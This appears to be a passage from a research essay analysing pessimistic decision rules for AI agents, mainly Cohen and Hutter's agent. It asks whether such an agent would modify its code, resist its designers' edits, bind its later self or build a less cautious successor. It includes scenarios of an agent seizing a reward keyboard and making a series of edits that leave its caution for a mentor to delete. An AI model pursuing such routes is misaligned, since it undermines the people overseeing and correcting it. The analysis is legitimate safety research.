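The proof also assumes the agent is certain that it will respond correctly to the answer. Neth argues in *Rational Aversion to Information* that an agent unsure whether it will update by conditioning can be rationally required to refuse free, relevant information. In the venture discussed earlier, where the probability of harm is 0.4, a small doubt is enough. The test was worth 0.34 to the agent. If the agent thinks there is a probability $r$ that it will read the result backwards, the test is worth $0.34-2.08r$, so it refuses the test when $r$ is above about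 0.16. An agent that distrusts its own reasoning could therefore stay pessimistic about the world.

### When the test itself is dangerous

Often the only way to find out what an action pays is to try it. Suppose a safe action pays 0.5 at every step. The agent believes an untried action pays 0.9 at every step with probability 0.1, and otherwise pays 0. One trial will reveal which is true. With a discount factor of $\gamma$, taking the safe action forever is worth $0.5/(1-\gamma)$.

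If failure is harmless, the agent loses one step and goes back to the safe action. The trial is then worth

$$0.1\times\frac{0.9}{1-\gamma}+0.9\times\frac{0.5\gamma}{1-\gamma}$$

This exceeds the value of the safe action if $0.09+0.45\gamma > 0.5$, which requires a $\gamma$ above about 0.91. If the agent thinks the untried action has only a 1% chance of working, the threshold rises to 0.992, and at 0.1% it is 0.9992. A patient enough agent will therefore run the trial however pessimistic its prior is, as long as it assigns success some probability, but an impatient agent may never learn whether the action works. Lanzani notes in *Dynamic Concern for Misspecification* that such learning traps can affect even Bayesians who have the true model among their hypotheses, unless they are infinitely patient.

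If failure instead means a reward of 0 forever, the trial is worth $0.09/(1-\gamma)$, which is less than $0.5/(1-\gamma)$ at every discount factor, so the agent never tries. More patience raises the value of a success and the loss from a permanent failure in the same proportion.

The agent can refuse the trial without being certain that the harm would be permanent. The trial has a 0.1 probability of success, which would add 0.4 to every later step, while a permanent failure would subtract 0.5 from each. Even an almost perfectly patient agent therefore refuses if it puts the total probability of permanent failure above 0.08. A pessimistic prior can last indefinitely if it assigns enough probability to irreversible harm from the test that would refute it. Refusing protects the agent if the trial would cause that harm, but if the pessimism is wrong, the agent gives up 0.4 a step and sees no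 evidence that could correct it.

A harmless laboratory test can end the agent's caution. Suppose the agent will risk permanent failure only if the probability of success is above 5/9, and it can get free, independent reports that are each right nine times in ten. One favorable report raises the probability from 0.1 to 0.5, which is still too low. A second raises it to 0.9, and the agent takes the risk.

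This works only if the prior lets the reports count as evidence. Suppose the agent also gives a probability of 0.2 to a world-model that predicts the same reports as if the action were safe, but disaster when someone tries it. A long run of mostly clean reports nearly rules out the ordinary failure model, but leaves this disaster model twice as probable as the safe model. The untried action is then worth 0.3, and the agent never takes it. More reports of the same kind won't help, though an agent may also learn from a mentor, as in Cohen and Hutter's design.

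### Why a worst-case agent may refuse to look

A worst-case agent that conditions each world-model separately may refuse information even when it is free and harmless. *The dilation phenomenon in robust Bayesian inference* (Wasserman and Seidenfeld, 1994) gives an example from the statistician Peter Walley. Someone tosses a coin twice. Each toss, considered alone, has a probability of 1/2 of landing heads, but the second may depend on the first in any way. For example, the tosses might always match or always differ.

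In another case of dilation, the agent's probability that the second toss lands heads is exactly 1/2 before it sees the first toss. Afterward, the probability could be anything from 0 to 1, whichever way the first toss landed.

The agent can now buy a bet for 0.4 that pays 1 if the second toss lands heads. Before the agent sees the first toss, the bet has an expected value of 0.1 under every model. Afterwards the worst case is a loss of 0.4, so the agent refuses. An agent that foresees this would pay up to 0.1 to avoid seeing the first toss, because looking would leave it with 0 instead of an expected 0.1.

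The worst case after heads is that the tosses always differ, and the worst case after tails is that they always match. Each possibility is bad after only one of the results, so they cancel out beforehand. In a comment printed with Wasserman and Seidenfeld's article, Constantinos Goutis suggested that dilation reveals existing uncertainty rather than creating it. The agent already knew little about how the tosses were related, but the precise figure of 1/2 concealed this.

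The result depends on the agent not knowing the direction of the relationship between the tosses. Wasserman and Seidenfeld report that learning about one event can dilate another only if at least one distribution in the set makes the two independent. If the agent instead knows that the tosses match at least 70% of the time, it can look, bet after heads and refuse after tails. This strategy guarantees 0.15 and makes looking worth 0.05 to the agent.

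If an agent has any imprecise probabilities and can flip independent fair coins, some event will dilate. That event may not matter to the agent's decisions, and Wasserman and Seidenfeld had no measure of how often it would. They do mention real cases, including an expert system (an early kind of AI program) in which Weichselberger and Pöhlmann noticed dilation and suggested not gathering the information that caused it.

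With the coin tosses, the information would have made the agent more cautious. The government in the earlier climate example has the opposite problem. Learning whether climate sensitivity is high could make it drop the policy with the known odds, so it would rather not find out.

The worst-case rule can also make an agent eager for information. Suppose an agent has two levers and two world-models. One model predicts that the left lever gives a reward of 1 and the right lever gives 0, and the other predicts the reverse. Choosing either lever outright guarantees nothing, and choosing by a coin flip guarantees an expected reward of 0.5. A harmless test that always identifies the correct model raises the guarantee to 1, because the agent can then drop the other model. The agent would give up to 0.5 of reward to run the test.

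However, suppose the test is wrong one time in a thousand. Either model could then have produced either result, so both stay in the set and the agent goes back to flipping a coin. An agent that conditions this way would give up as much as 0.5 for a perfect test but nothing for this one, even though a plan to follow its result would guarantee 0.999.

### Looking without changing the plan

Ye's *The Value of Evidence in Decision-Making* explains why an agent that is sure to follow its best advance plan never loses from free information. Without a test, an agent facing the levers has two plans, pulling the left one or pulling the right one. With a test it has four, because it can also do what the test recommends or the opposite. The original two are still available, so the best of the four can't be worse than the best of the two.

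The argument works for any way of ranking plans, including by their worst case, as long as the agent acts on the ranking it had before it looked. With Walley's coin, such an agent can look at the first toss, bet anyway and keep its guaranteed 0.1. If it ranks its options again after looking, it may pick a plan from the larger set that is worse by its earlier ranking.

Ye extends the argument to choices between a better test and a worse one. Someone with a weather forecast that is right 90% of the time can add noise to imitate a forecast that is right 80% of the time. If they follow the forecast with probability 7/8 and do the opposite otherwise, they respond correctly with probability $0.9\times7/8+0.1\times1/8=0.8$. Any pattern of behaviour possible with the worse forecast is therefore also possible with the better one.

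This doesn't cover cases where making an observation changes the game the agent is playing. Grünwald and Halpern point out that if their imaginary bookie also sees the observation before choosing a distribution, the information may help the bookie more than the agent. The agent can then be worse off than if it had never had the chance to learn.

Dynamically consistent updates also remove the motive to stay ignorant. With the infra-Bayesian update, the agent keeps the bet after looking. If the agent instead enlarges its set of models until the set is rectangular, the set for Walley's coin includes a model in which the second toss always lands tails. The agent then refuses the bet from the start, so looking doesn't change its decision.

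### Can free evidence be bad?

Some philosophers hold that a rational agent should be sophisticated rather than resolute. Bradley and Steele (2016) take this view in *Can free evidence be bad?* and ask which decision rules would lead a sophisticated agent to pay to avoid information.

In the main example, two urns hold ten marbles each. Ten of the marbles are black and ten are white, but the agent doesn't know how they are divided between the urns. A fair coin selects an urn, and someone draws a marble from it. A bet on black wins 3 or loses 1. Before the agent knows which urn the coin selected, the bet has an expected value of 1. Once it knows, the expected value could be anything from −1 to 3, so a worst-case agent refuses the bet. It would therefore pay any amount less than 1 to avoid learning which urn was selected.

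Bradley and Steele compare the agent's set of distributions to a committee of ordinary Bayesians. Mrs. Black is sure that all the black marbles are in urn X, and Mr. White is sure that they are all in urn Y. Good's theorem applies to each of them, so each would want to learn which urn it is if they could decide alone what to do next. Mrs. Black would bet if it was X and refuse if it was Y, for an expected value of 1.5. But the committee decides by the worst case, so it will refuse the bet whichever urn it is. Knowing this, every member agrees that the committee should not learn which urn it is.

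Bradley and Steele prefer a more permissive rule, which excludes an option only if every member of the committee thinks another option is better. After the committee learns which urn it is, its members disagree, so it may either bet or refuse. Mrs. Black can't predict what it will do, so learning could be worth −0.5, 0, 1 or 1.5 to her. Paying a small fee to stay ignorant is worth slightly less than 1. Neither is clearly better, so the rule allows either.

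They prove that this rule never requires an agent to avoid free evidence. Whatever the evidence turns out to be, the committee might choose the action that a given member thinks best. After learning, the committee might therefore do what this member would have done alone. By Good's theorem, the member must consider that outcome at least as good as staying ignorant. No member can then be certain that ignorance is better, so the rule can't exclude learning.

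Bradley and Steele don't think any plausible rule for sets of probabilities can prevent such payments altogether. A rule that ranks all options, as the worst-case rule does, must violate the independence axiom of expected utility theory. Under this axiom, someone who prefers A to B should also prefer "A if a certain event happens, otherwise C" to "B if it happens, otherwise C". An agent whose preference reverses between the two cases will pay not to learn whether the event has happened.

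This also affects cautious agents that don't use sets of probabilities. Ye gives an example based on the philosopher Lara Buchak's theory of risk-weighted expected utility, in which a cautious agent gives less weight to the chance of doing well. One lottery pays 2, 1 or 0 with probabilities of 1/6, 1/3 and 1/2. Another pays −1, 4 or 0 in the same three cases. The agent values the safer lottery at 0.28 and the riskier one at 0.14. If it learned that the third case was false, it would value them at 1.11 and 1.22 and take the riskier one. Before learning this, it values that plan at only 0.14, so it turns down a free test of whether the third case is true because the result might lead it to take the riskier lottery.

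The permissive rule doesn't require the agent to stay ignorant, but it also doesn't require it to be careful, which is a serious drawback for a designer who wants caution. At the plant, the new process is better under the sound model and running as usual is better under the faulty one, so the rule allows either.

### Concern that rises and falls with the evidence

So far the agent's evidence has changed but its degree of pessimism hasn't. In Lanzani's economic model, the pessimism itself responds to evidence. The agent has a set of simple models and a prior $\mu$ over them, but it worries that none of them is exactly right. It values an action at

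$$\sum_q \mu(q)\ \min_p\left(E_p[u]+\frac{1}{\lambda}R(p\,\|\,q)\right)$$

For each model $q$, the agent considers other distributions $p$ under which the action would turn out worse. The relative entropy $R$ measures how far $p$ departs from $q$, and distributions further from the model count for less. The number $\lambda$ measures the agent's concern. As $\lambda$ approaches 0, the formula becomes ordinary expected utility, and as $\lambda$ grows, the formula approaches the worst outcome the models allow.

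Suppose the agent's only model predicts that a new process yields 1 with probability 0.9 and otherwise 0, while running as usual is certain to yield 0.6. The new process is worth 0.9 to an agent with no concern, 0.64 if $\lambda$ is 3 and 0.45 if $\lambda$ is 5. The agent stops preferring the new process when $\lambda$ passes about 3.4.

The agent adjusts $\lambda$ by checking how much better the best distribution from a much broader class explains its record than its own best model does. The logarithm of the likelihood ratio between the two, divided by the number of observations, gives the average misfit, and the agent can set its concern in proportion to that misfit. Lanzani shows that this rule can come arbitrarily close to meeting two standards. The first is a safety standard, under which the agent earns nearly as much in the long run as it could have guaranteed against every possible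 outcome, even if its models are wrong. The second is that if its models are nearly right, the agent does about as well as a Bayesian with correct models, apart from the learning traps mentioned earlier. An ordinary expected-utility maximizer can fail the first standard, and an agent that always uses the worst-case rule can fail the second.

Where behaviour eventually settles depends on how strongly the agent reacts to misfit:

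| Reaction to misfit | Long-run choice, if behaviour settles |
|---|---|
| Lenient: concern shrinks relative to the average misfit | Expected utility under the best-fitting models |
| Proportional to the average misfit | An intermediate degree of caution, set by the remaining misfit |
| Demanding: concern grows relative to the average misfit | The worst case over everything the models don't rule out |

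These results apply when none of the models exactly predicts the outcomes of the action the agent settles on. A demanding agent becomes a permanent pessimist because it treats small failures of its models as decisive. If a model does fit exactly, the average misfit tends to 0, and under the proportional rule the agent's concern does too.

An agent's behaviour may also never settle. Lanzani applies the model to a central bank whose own models explain the results of a conservative policy well but miss the extra variability in inflation that an aggressive policy causes. Under the conservative policy, the bank's models fit well, so its concern falls until it tries the aggressive policy. The models then fit badly, its concern rises, and it returns to the conservative policy. Lanzani derives the share of time the bank spends on each policy if those shares settle.

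The bank doesn't try the aggressive policy in order to learn about it. All of Lanzani's agents choose only for the current step, and a forward-looking version could be dynamically inconsistent, so the model doesn't show whether a worst-case agent would seek information. It does show another way caution can fade. The agent measures misfit only on the actions it has taken, but applies one level of concern to every action, including those it hasn't tried. At the chemical plant, a thousand uneventful days of running as usual would reduce the agent's concern about the untested process too, although they provide no evidence about it. The central bank can return to its conservative policy after a bad result, but an agent that wrecked the plant would become cautious again too late to prevent the damage.

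## Would Cohen and Hutter's pessimistic agent modify itself?

Cohen and Hutter's 2020 agent can learn about an action by watching a mentor, so it doesn't have to risk a disaster to learn. Its decision rule is pessimistic, and its beliefs determine which world-models the rule considers. Cohen and Hutter proved that if the agent is pessimistic enough, it probably won't cause a kind of event that has never happened before. Rewriting its own code could be such an event, so the proof gives some reason to expect that the agent won't do it.

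### How the agent chooses

The agent has a list of world-models, possibly infinite, and gives each one a positive prior probability. A number $\beta$ between 0 and 1 sets its pessimism. At each step it does four things:

1. It updates the probabilities of its world-models by conditioning on everything that has happened.
2. It ranks the models by probability and takes them from the top until their total exceeds $\beta$.
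3. It finds the policy with the highest worst-case value over those models.
4. It either takes that policy's next action or lets the mentor choose.

The third step is the worst-case rule, applied to a set that depends on the history $h$ so far:

$$\pi_h=\arg\max_{\pi}\ \min_{\nu\in M_h^{\beta}}V_\nu^{\pi}(h)$$

Here $M_h^{\beta}$ is the set from the second step, and $V_\nu^{\pi}(h)$ is the discounted reward that world-model $\nu$ predicts from now on, rescaled to lie between 0 and 1.

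Suppose the plant's agent has a $\beta$ of 0.9 and three models, A, B and C, with probabilities of 0.75, 0.20 and 0.05. Model A alone falls short of 0.9, but A and B together reach 0.95, so the agent considers those two and ignores C. With a $\beta$ of 0.7, it would consider only A and would no longer be pessimistic.

For the fourth step, the agent also has a list of possible mentor policies and updates their probabilities whenever the mentor acts. It draws one mentor policy and one world-model according to their probabilities, and calculates how well that policy would do in that world. It asks for help if the result exceeds its own worst-case value by more than a random positive amount. Suppose its worst-case value is 0.6, the mentor policy would get 0.8, and the random amount is equally likely to be anything up to 2. The agent then asks with probability 0.1. It also asks whenever every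 policy has a worst-case value of 0.

### What it learns

Cohen and Hutter assume that the agent's lists include the true world-model and the mentor's true policy, so a model that keeps predicting worse than the true one loses its probability. The models that remain in the set must eventually predict the consequences of the agent's actual actions correctly, but they can still be wrong about everything else, such as an untried process at the plant.

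In the long run, the agent's own policy does at least as well as the mentor's, and the probability that it asks for help falls to zero. Roughly, if the mentor kept outperforming the agent by some fixed amount, the agent would keep asking often enough to learn what the mentor's choices lead to. Its worst-case estimate of the value of copying the mentor would then approach the true value, so it could do as well as the mentor without help.

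The agent can also outperform its mentor. Suppose the mentor tosses a fair coin to choose between heads and tails, where heads always earns a reward of 1 and tails earns 0.5. Cohen and Hutter show that, whatever its $\beta$, the agent ends up choosing heads more than half the time.

None of this rules out an early catastrophe. Plaut, Liévano-Karim and colleagues (2025), in *Safe Learning Under Irreversible Dynamics via Asking for Help*, point out that guarantees of this kind measure performance from whatever situation the agent has reached. An agent that wrecked the plant on its first day could meet the standard by managing what was left as well as the mentor would. Plaut and colleagues instead compare their agent with a mentor who starts from the same initial state, so an early wreck counts against the agent. They prove that the agent's average shortfall and rate of queries both tend to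 zero, but they have to assume that lessons from one state carry over to similar states. Cohen and Hutter don't assume this, and they deal with catastrophes in a separate theorem.

### Why it avoids unprecedented events

In Cohen and Hutter's formalism, an event is a set of histories that each end with an action, and the event happens when an action completes one of those histories. *RL, but don't do anything I wouldn't do* (Cohen, Bengio and colleagues, 2024) reuses this definition and gives the example of an action that will probably send an email to the White House.

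The proof constructs a twin of the true world-model. For an event $E$, the twin makes the same predictions as the true model until $E$ happens, then predicts zero reward forever. Cohen and Hutter let the agent's list contain every world-model that a program can compute within certain limits of time and memory, so the twin is on the list if checking for $E$ fits within those limits.

Until $E$ happens, the true model and its twin give the same probability to everything the agent observes. Conditioning on those observations therefore keeps the ratio between the two models' own probabilities fixed, so the twin can lose probability only if the true model does. The true model's probability has at most a 1% chance of ever falling to a hundredth of its starting value. This is because one divided by that probability behaves like a gambler's money in a fair game, and a gambler who starts with a dollar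 has at most a 1% chance of ever reaching a hundred.

The models that the agent leaves out have a total probability of less than $1-\beta$. If the twin's probability is higher than that, it must be in the set, and any policy whose next action causes $E$ has a worst-case value of 0. If another policy has a positive value, the agent prefers it, and if none does, the agent asks the mentor. In both cases the agent doesn't cause $E$ by its own choice. If $w(\mu_E)$ is the twin's prior probability, then

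$$P(\text{the agent's own choice is the first to cause }E)\ \le\ \frac{1-\beta}{w(\mu_E)}$$

Cohen and Hutter also show that $E$ is probably not useful to the agent as a means to something else. They call an event "possibly instrumentally useful" if the agent could cause it at some point and still expect a positive value from then on. While the twin is in the set, the worst-case value from that point on is 0, whatever the agent planned to do next.

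### How much pessimism this takes

Suppose the twin has a prior probability of one in a billion and the designers want to be 99% sure that the agent won't be the first to cause $E$. The bound then requires

$$1-\beta\ \le\ 0.01\times10^{-9}=10^{-11}$$

so $\beta$ has to be about 0.99999999999.

One in a billion is a plausible figure. Cohen and colleagues use a prior that halves a model's probability for every extra bit in the program that computes it. If the test for $E$ takes 30 extra bits, the twin has about a billionth of the true model's probability. Learning from the mentor for a long time can raise the true model's probability, but it raises the twin's in proportion, so the ratio between them stays the same. Every 10 further bits in the description of $E$ make the required $1-\beta$ about a thousand times smaller.

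The same $\beta$ covers every event whose twin has a prior probability of at least one in a billion. The proof applies to all of these events at once, because each twin stays in the set as long as the true model keeps enough of its probability. So the designers don't have to list the events or know how to describe them. But the agent will avoid harmless new events as readily as dangerous ones.

### Self-modification as the unprecedented event

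Cohen and Hutter don't apply the theorem to self-modification, but it seems to apply there too. Let $E$ be "the next action will change the agent's decision-making code", and suppose this has never happened. The twin then predicts that everything will continue as usual until someone edits the code, and that there will never be any reward afterwards. If $\beta$ is high enough, the agent probably won't be the first to make such an edit, and it will see no benefit in making one.

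The expected-utility maximizer discussed earlier keeps its prior because it expects a successor with different beliefs to make worse choices. Cohen and Hutter's agent would instead refuse an edit simply because it is new. It would turn down a change that fixed a bug or made it more cautious, as well as one that made it bolder. It might even refuse to install an exact copy of its own program, so it would be reflectively stable only in the sense that it wouldn't build any successor.

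The pessimistic agent might also be easier to correct than the realistic agents discussed earlier, which resist changes to their goals. Locking the designers out of the computer would also be unprecedented, so the agent probably wouldn't be the first to do it. If it predicted zero reward both from blocking an edit and from allowing one, it would ask the mentor.

### A set that changes overnight

Because the agent rebuilds its set of models at every step, there is also reason to expect it to interfere with its later self. This is another inference from the design, illustrated here with models A, B and C. Suppose a supplier may offer the plant a new catalyst tomorrow. In model C, the supplier is getting rid of a dangerous batch, so an offer is much more likely. Running as usual is worth 0.6 under every model.

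| Model | Probability today | Probability of an offer | Probability after an offer | Value of using the catalyst |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| A | 0.75 | 0.2 | 0.64 | 0.9 |
| B | 0.20 | 0.2 | 0.17 | 0.7 |
| C | 0.05 | 0.9 | 0.19 | 0 |

Today the agent considers only models A and B. A plan to accept any offer has a value of 0.66 under A and 0.62 under B, so it beats running as usual. But if the offer comes, A and C become the two most likely models. Their combined probability is only 0.83, which is too low for the agent to leave out B, so it has to consider all three. Accepting the catalyst now has a worst-case value of 0, so the agent refuses. Its later self is more cautious than its earlier self wanted, and the earlier self would gain 0.02 in the worst case by forcing the later self to accept.

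Evidence can also remove a model from the set. If an observation has a probability of 0.9 under A and 0.2 under each of the other models, A's probability rises to 0.93 and the agent considers only A. If the agent can then install a pump that is worth 0.7 under A and 0.1 under B, it will do so, although its earlier self, which still considered B, would have planned to refuse. The earlier self would therefore want to bind the later one to be more cautious.

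The agent would act on these disagreements only if it foresaw them. At each step, it chooses a complete policy as if it will follow that policy from then on. But it takes only one action before choosing again with a new set of world-models. Like the naive agent discussed earlier, it would therefore give up no reward to bind its later self.

A version of the agent that predicted its own future sets would have a motive to bind itself. If it could do so only through an unprecedented rewrite, the rewrite would still score 0 as long as a zero-reward twin was in the set. At a $\beta$ of 0.9, however, a twin is certain to be included only if its probability is above 0.1. The agent might also be able to bind itself in a familiar way, for instance by signing a contract today to buy the catalyst if the supplier offers it.

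Raising $\beta$ to 0.95 would remove the disagreement over the catalyst, because the agent would consider C from the start. But other observations could still change the set of models it considers. Even with a fixed set, the agent could abandon its plan, because it conditions each model separately on what it observes and then looks for a new worst case.

Cohen and Hutter's algorithm for approximating their agent handles this last problem differently. At every future step in its calculation, it takes the minimum over the models again, as if nature could switch from one model to another. In the guessing game with COPY and REVERSE HEADS, the formula gives an agent that can't randomize a guarantee of 0.5, but the algorithm gives it only 0.25. Like using a rectangular set, taking the minimum again at each step makes the plan consistent but more pessimistic. The algorithm doesn't anticipate changes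 in the set of models.

### Edits with a precedent

The theorem no longer applies to an event once it has happened. If the mentor edits the code and rewards continue, the twin's prediction was false, and conditioning eliminates the twin. The histories in Cohen and Hutter's formalism record actions, observations and rewards, but not who chose each action, so the mentor's edit also counts as a precedent for an edit by the agent.

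This matters most if the mentor is a software engineer who builds AI systems. *Pessimistic Bayesianism for conservative optimization and imitation* (Cohen, 2023) describes the result as covering only novel events that "a mentor would never cause". If the mentor regularly updates control programs, self-modification in general doesn't meet that condition. A narrower event, such as removing the worst-case rule, might still be unprecedented, but it would take more bits to describe and so require a higher $\beta$.

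The agent might also reach an unprecedented result through a series of familiar edits. The final edit, which completes the removal of the rule, would still be an event in itself. If a program could recognize that event, the agent would probably stop just before making the edit.

But the mentor might then make the final edit. The coin-tossing example shows how this can happen. Let $E$ be the moment when an outside observer becomes 99% certain that the choices don't come from a fair coin. $E$ would probably never happen if the mentor made every choice, but it is certain to happen with the agent involved, because the agent chooses heads too often. At a high enough $\beta$, though, the agent probably won't make the choice that makes $E$ happen, so the mentor probably will. Similarly, an agent could make a series of permissible edits that left its caution dependent on a few lines of code, which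 the mentor might then delete during routine maintenance.

*Fully General Online Imitation Learning* (2021) describes a related agent that applies pessimism to predicting a human demonstrator. For each action, the imitator uses the lowest probability that any of its leading models of the demonstrator gives. Suppose one model gives "leave the code alone" a probability of 0.9 and "edit it" 0.1, while another gives them 0.7 and 0.3. The imitator leaves the code alone with probability 0.7, edits it with probability 0.1 and asks the demonstrator with the remaining 0.2. If one of the leading models gave editing a probability of zero, the imitator would never edit the code by its own choice. But Cohen and colleagues make clear that the guarantee covers only things that the demonstrators never attempt.

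### Events the agent cannot recognize

The theorem also requires a test for $E$ that fits within the limits on the agent's world-models. It's fairly easy to check whether an action changes a particular file. Checking whether an edit will eventually make the program less cautious is much harder, since it may require predicting everything the edited program would do. Cohen notes a similar difficulty with delayed effects in the post that introduced the design online. "An action that will eventually cause $E$" is itself an event, and it happens as soon as the agent acts, but the test for it may exceed the limits even if the test for $E$ doesn't.

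Designers could respond by choosing a broad event that is easy to detect, such as any change to the decision-making files. The agent would then refuse harmless edits too, which may be acceptable. A test like this still wouldn't detect a less cautious program on another computer.

### What if the true model is missing?

Cohen and Hutter's proof assumes that the agent's list of world-models includes the true one, which they consider harmless if the list is large enough. But the safety theorem limits the time and memory each model can use, and the real world contains the agent's own computer. The agent has to work through many models to choose a single action, so a model that reproduced the computer exactly might exceed those limits.

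Part of the protection can survive without a true model. Every model on the list, true or false, has a zero-reward twin. Suppose each twin is at least a billionth as probable as its original, as it would be under a prior based on program length if the test for $E$ took 30 bits. Until $E$ happens, the twins together have at least a billionth of the total probability. If $1-\beta$ is smaller than that, the agent can't exclude them all, so causing $E$ still has a worst-case value of 0.

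Under such a prior, the agent is therefore reluctant to be the first to edit its code even if it has no true model of the world. But the results about matching the mentor and needing less help require a true model, so an agent without one might keep its code intact but perform badly.

### A policy outside the world

Another limitation of the formalism is that the agent's policy isn't part of the world its models describe. Suppose an action would overwrite the agent's program with one that opens valves at random. A world-model can predict that the files will change, but the agent's calculation still assumes that its chosen policy will supply all later actions. According to *Self-Modification of Policy and Utility Function in Rational Agents*, agents whose world view doesn't allow actions to affect the agent itself are typically ignorant agents, which are indifferent to self-modification.

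The zero-reward twin partly compensates for this. It predicts a penalty for the edit itself, so the agent avoids the edit without having to understand how it would affect its later choices. But if the edit has a precedent, or the twin isn't in the set, the agent loses this protection and may modify itself by accident. The theorem also assumes that the same agent chooses at every step, so it guarantees nothing about the machine's behaviour after the mentor or a hardware fault has changed the program.

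Cohen and Hutter defend world-models of this kind in *Imitation Learning is Probably Existentially Safe*, while discussing a different type of system. They argue that world-models "can and must have inputs and outputs", because an agent needs some function to evaluate actions it won't take. This is a good reason to treat actions as inputs, but it doesn't require the agent to ignore changes to its policy. The realistic agents described earlier evaluate actions in the same way and still take such changes into account.

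A pessimistic agent could use the same approach, and would then know what it would lose by overwriting its program with a random one. But it could also foresee that its later self would refuse the catalyst, which would give it a motive to modify itself that the original design lacks.

### Would it ever stop asking for help?

Cohen and Hutter can't say how long the agent's requests for help will take to die away, and with a $\beta$ of 0.99999999999 it could be a very long time. Some unprecedented events, such as the arrival of a new calendar year, will happen whatever the agent does. If the agent's set of models includes one in which all reward stops at midnight on New Year's Eve, every action has a worst-case value of 0 when midnight arrives, and the agent has to ask the mentor. Once rewards continue past midnight, the agent can discard that model, but other models may predict the same for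 a later date.

Cohen and colleagues prove that simple events will keep happening for the first time. With time, the complexity of the simplest unprecedented event still to come grows more slowly than any computable function that tends to infinity. They compare this with self-driving cars, which keep meeting new road conditions despite enormous amounts of training data. An agent that takes almost every simple disaster hypothesis seriously could therefore need its mentor for longer than anyone would want to run the agent.

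Cohen shared this concern. In the post introducing his work with Hutter, he wrote that he didn't know how useful the agent would be if it were pessimistic enough for people to be confident it was safe. He also thought it might never become much better than a human. In a comment on the post, the AI safety researcher Rohin Shah worried that the agent might end up always deferring to its mentor. Such an agent wouldn't modify itself, but the mentor would choose all its actions. Mentors can also be expensive or unavailable, which is why *Learning When Not to Learn* (Plaut, 2025) studies agents that can abstain from acting instead of asking for help.

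Cohen and Hutter's informal argument that the agent would be useful concerns a version with a $\beta$ of 0.99, which is much less pessimistic than one that meets the safety bound worked out above. They suspect that people very often fail to exploit patterns that their own observations make 99% certain, and they expect the agent to use them. An agent that met the safety bound might ignore a pattern until the pattern was 99.999999999% certain.

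Cohen hoped that much less pessimism would be enough in practice. He imagined an agent with two hypotheses about its rewards. The first is that they depend on how satisfied its operators are, and the second is that they depend on which keys someone presses on a certain keyboard. Under the second hypothesis, seizing the keyboard would be worthwhile. But a pessimistic agent that also took the first hypothesis seriously would leave the keyboard alone, because it would expect seizing it to upset the operators.

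The same reasoning could apply to an unauthorized edit. If the hypothesis about satisfied operators had a probability of 0.2, any $\beta$ above 0.8 would guarantee that the set includes it. The agent would then expect little reward from an edit its operators would object to, even without a far-fetched model in which all reward ends. This depends on the operators objecting to the edit, and on the hypothesis predicting that they will. Cohen and Hutter ask for more rigour in reassuring arguments of this sort than in worrying ones.

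Nobody can run the agent as defined, except with a very simple list of models. Cohen suggested approximating the worst case with an adversary that searches for a simple world-model consistent with the past but in which the agent's plan goes badly. He also warned that the safety results might not hold for practical approximations.

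## What kind of successor would a pessimistic agent build?

Cohen and Hutter's agent, at a high enough $\beta$, probably won't build a successor if nobody has built one before. A pessimistic agent without that aversion to novelty has to compare designs. Since choosing a successor amounts to choosing a policy, the builder can use its own decision rule to score each design. A builder with a pessimistic prior gives a copy of itself the top score, but one that judges designs by their worst case may not.

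### Four players for one game

Suppose a worst-case builder has to appoint, before the coin lands, a player for the guessing game with COPY and REVERSE HEADS. All four candidates below say "tails" after tails. They differ only in $q$, the probability of saying "tails" after heads.

| Successor | $q$ | Value in COPY | Value in REVERSE HEADS | Guarantee |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Copy that conditions and replans | 0.5 | 0.75 | 0.5 | 0.5 |
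| Program that carries out the advance plan | 0.75 | 0.625 | 0.625 | 0.625 |
| Bayesian with even odds on the two games | anything | 0.5 to 1 | 0.25 to 0.75 | 0.25 to 0.625 |
| Bayesian that gives COPY a probability of 0.9 | 0 | 1 | 0.25 | 0.25 |

The hopeful Bayesian in the last row expects 0.925, but the builder judges successors only by their guarantees and ranks it below the copy. The builder's first choice is the program that carries out the plan. This program needs only two instructions, one for heads and one for tails, so it needs no world-models and never searches for a worst case.

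So an agent that uses a worst-case rule can prefer to build a successor without it. The rule isn't reflectively stable here, but the successor still follows the cautious policy.

### How does the Bayesian break its ties?

The Bayesian with even odds has the least favourable prior for this game. If it thought COPY was more likely, it would match the coin, and if it thought REVERSE HEADS was more likely, it would always say "tails". Either way, it would expect more than 0.625. At even odds it expects 0.625, which is also the best guarantee. But it expects this whatever $q$ is, so nothing in its beliefs or goals leads it to choose $q = 0.75$. If the builder doesn't know how the successor breaks ties, it has to allow for $q = 0$, which guarantees only 0.25, so it would prefer the copy.

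Grünwald and Dawid (2004), in *Game theory, maximum entropy, minimum discrepancy and robust Bayesian decision theory*, describe the same difficulty for someone predicting a coin that could have any weighting. As with Sir Percy's coin, every guess is equally good under the least favourable prior, but only an even mixture of guesses has the best worst case. If the person instead states a probability and is penalised based on the squared error, 0.5 is the only best answer for a fair coin.

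Ties like this arise whenever the best worst-case plan needs randomness. The expected utility of a random mixture is the average of the expected utilities of its parts, so a Bayesian successor that considers the mixture optimal must consider each part optimal too. It will therefore be indifferent about whether to randomize.

Adjusting the prior doesn't help. If the successor gives REVERSE HEADS a probability of 0.51, it always says "tails" and guarantees 0.5. At 0.49 it matches the coin and guarantees 0.25.

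A result from Grünwald and Halpern suggests a way to break the tie. They prove that, at equilibrium, the agent's plan does equally badly under every distribution to which the bookie gives any weight. In the guessing game, that means the plan is worth the same in COPY as in REVERSE HEADS, which is true only when $q$ is 0.75. The builder could tell the successor to break ties by picking the answer worth the same in both games. But the successor would then be comparing models one at a time again, so this tie-breaker would bring back part of the worst-case rule.

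The tie could also matter a generation later. If the Bayesian with even odds builds its own successor, it will value the hopeful Bayesian at 0.625, the same as every other candidate in the table, so it could choose that one. The guarantee could therefore fall from 0.625 to 0.25 in two steps, although neither builder would expect to lose anything by its own standard.

### Successors for problems nobody foresaw

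The program that carries out the plan is best only in the game the builder wrote it for. In the earlier variant where COPY and REVERSE HEADS swap their payoffs after tails, the best $q$ is 0.25, but the program still uses 0.75, which guarantees only 0.375. The copy that conditions and replans still sets $q$ to 0.5, which guarantees 0.5. If the builder expects changes like this and cannot write a new plan for each, it may prefer the copy.

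A builder might want to approve a successor once and then let it handle whatever comes up. *A Decision-Theoretic Approach for Managing Misalignment* (2025) uses a theorem from Dorst and colleagues to show when an expected-utility maximizer would delegate this way to an agent with the same payoffs but possibly different beliefs. The builder is willing to delegate every possible decision if and only if it *totally trusts* the agent. This means that whenever the builder learns that the agent expects some quantity to be at least a certain amount, the builder comes to expect that too.

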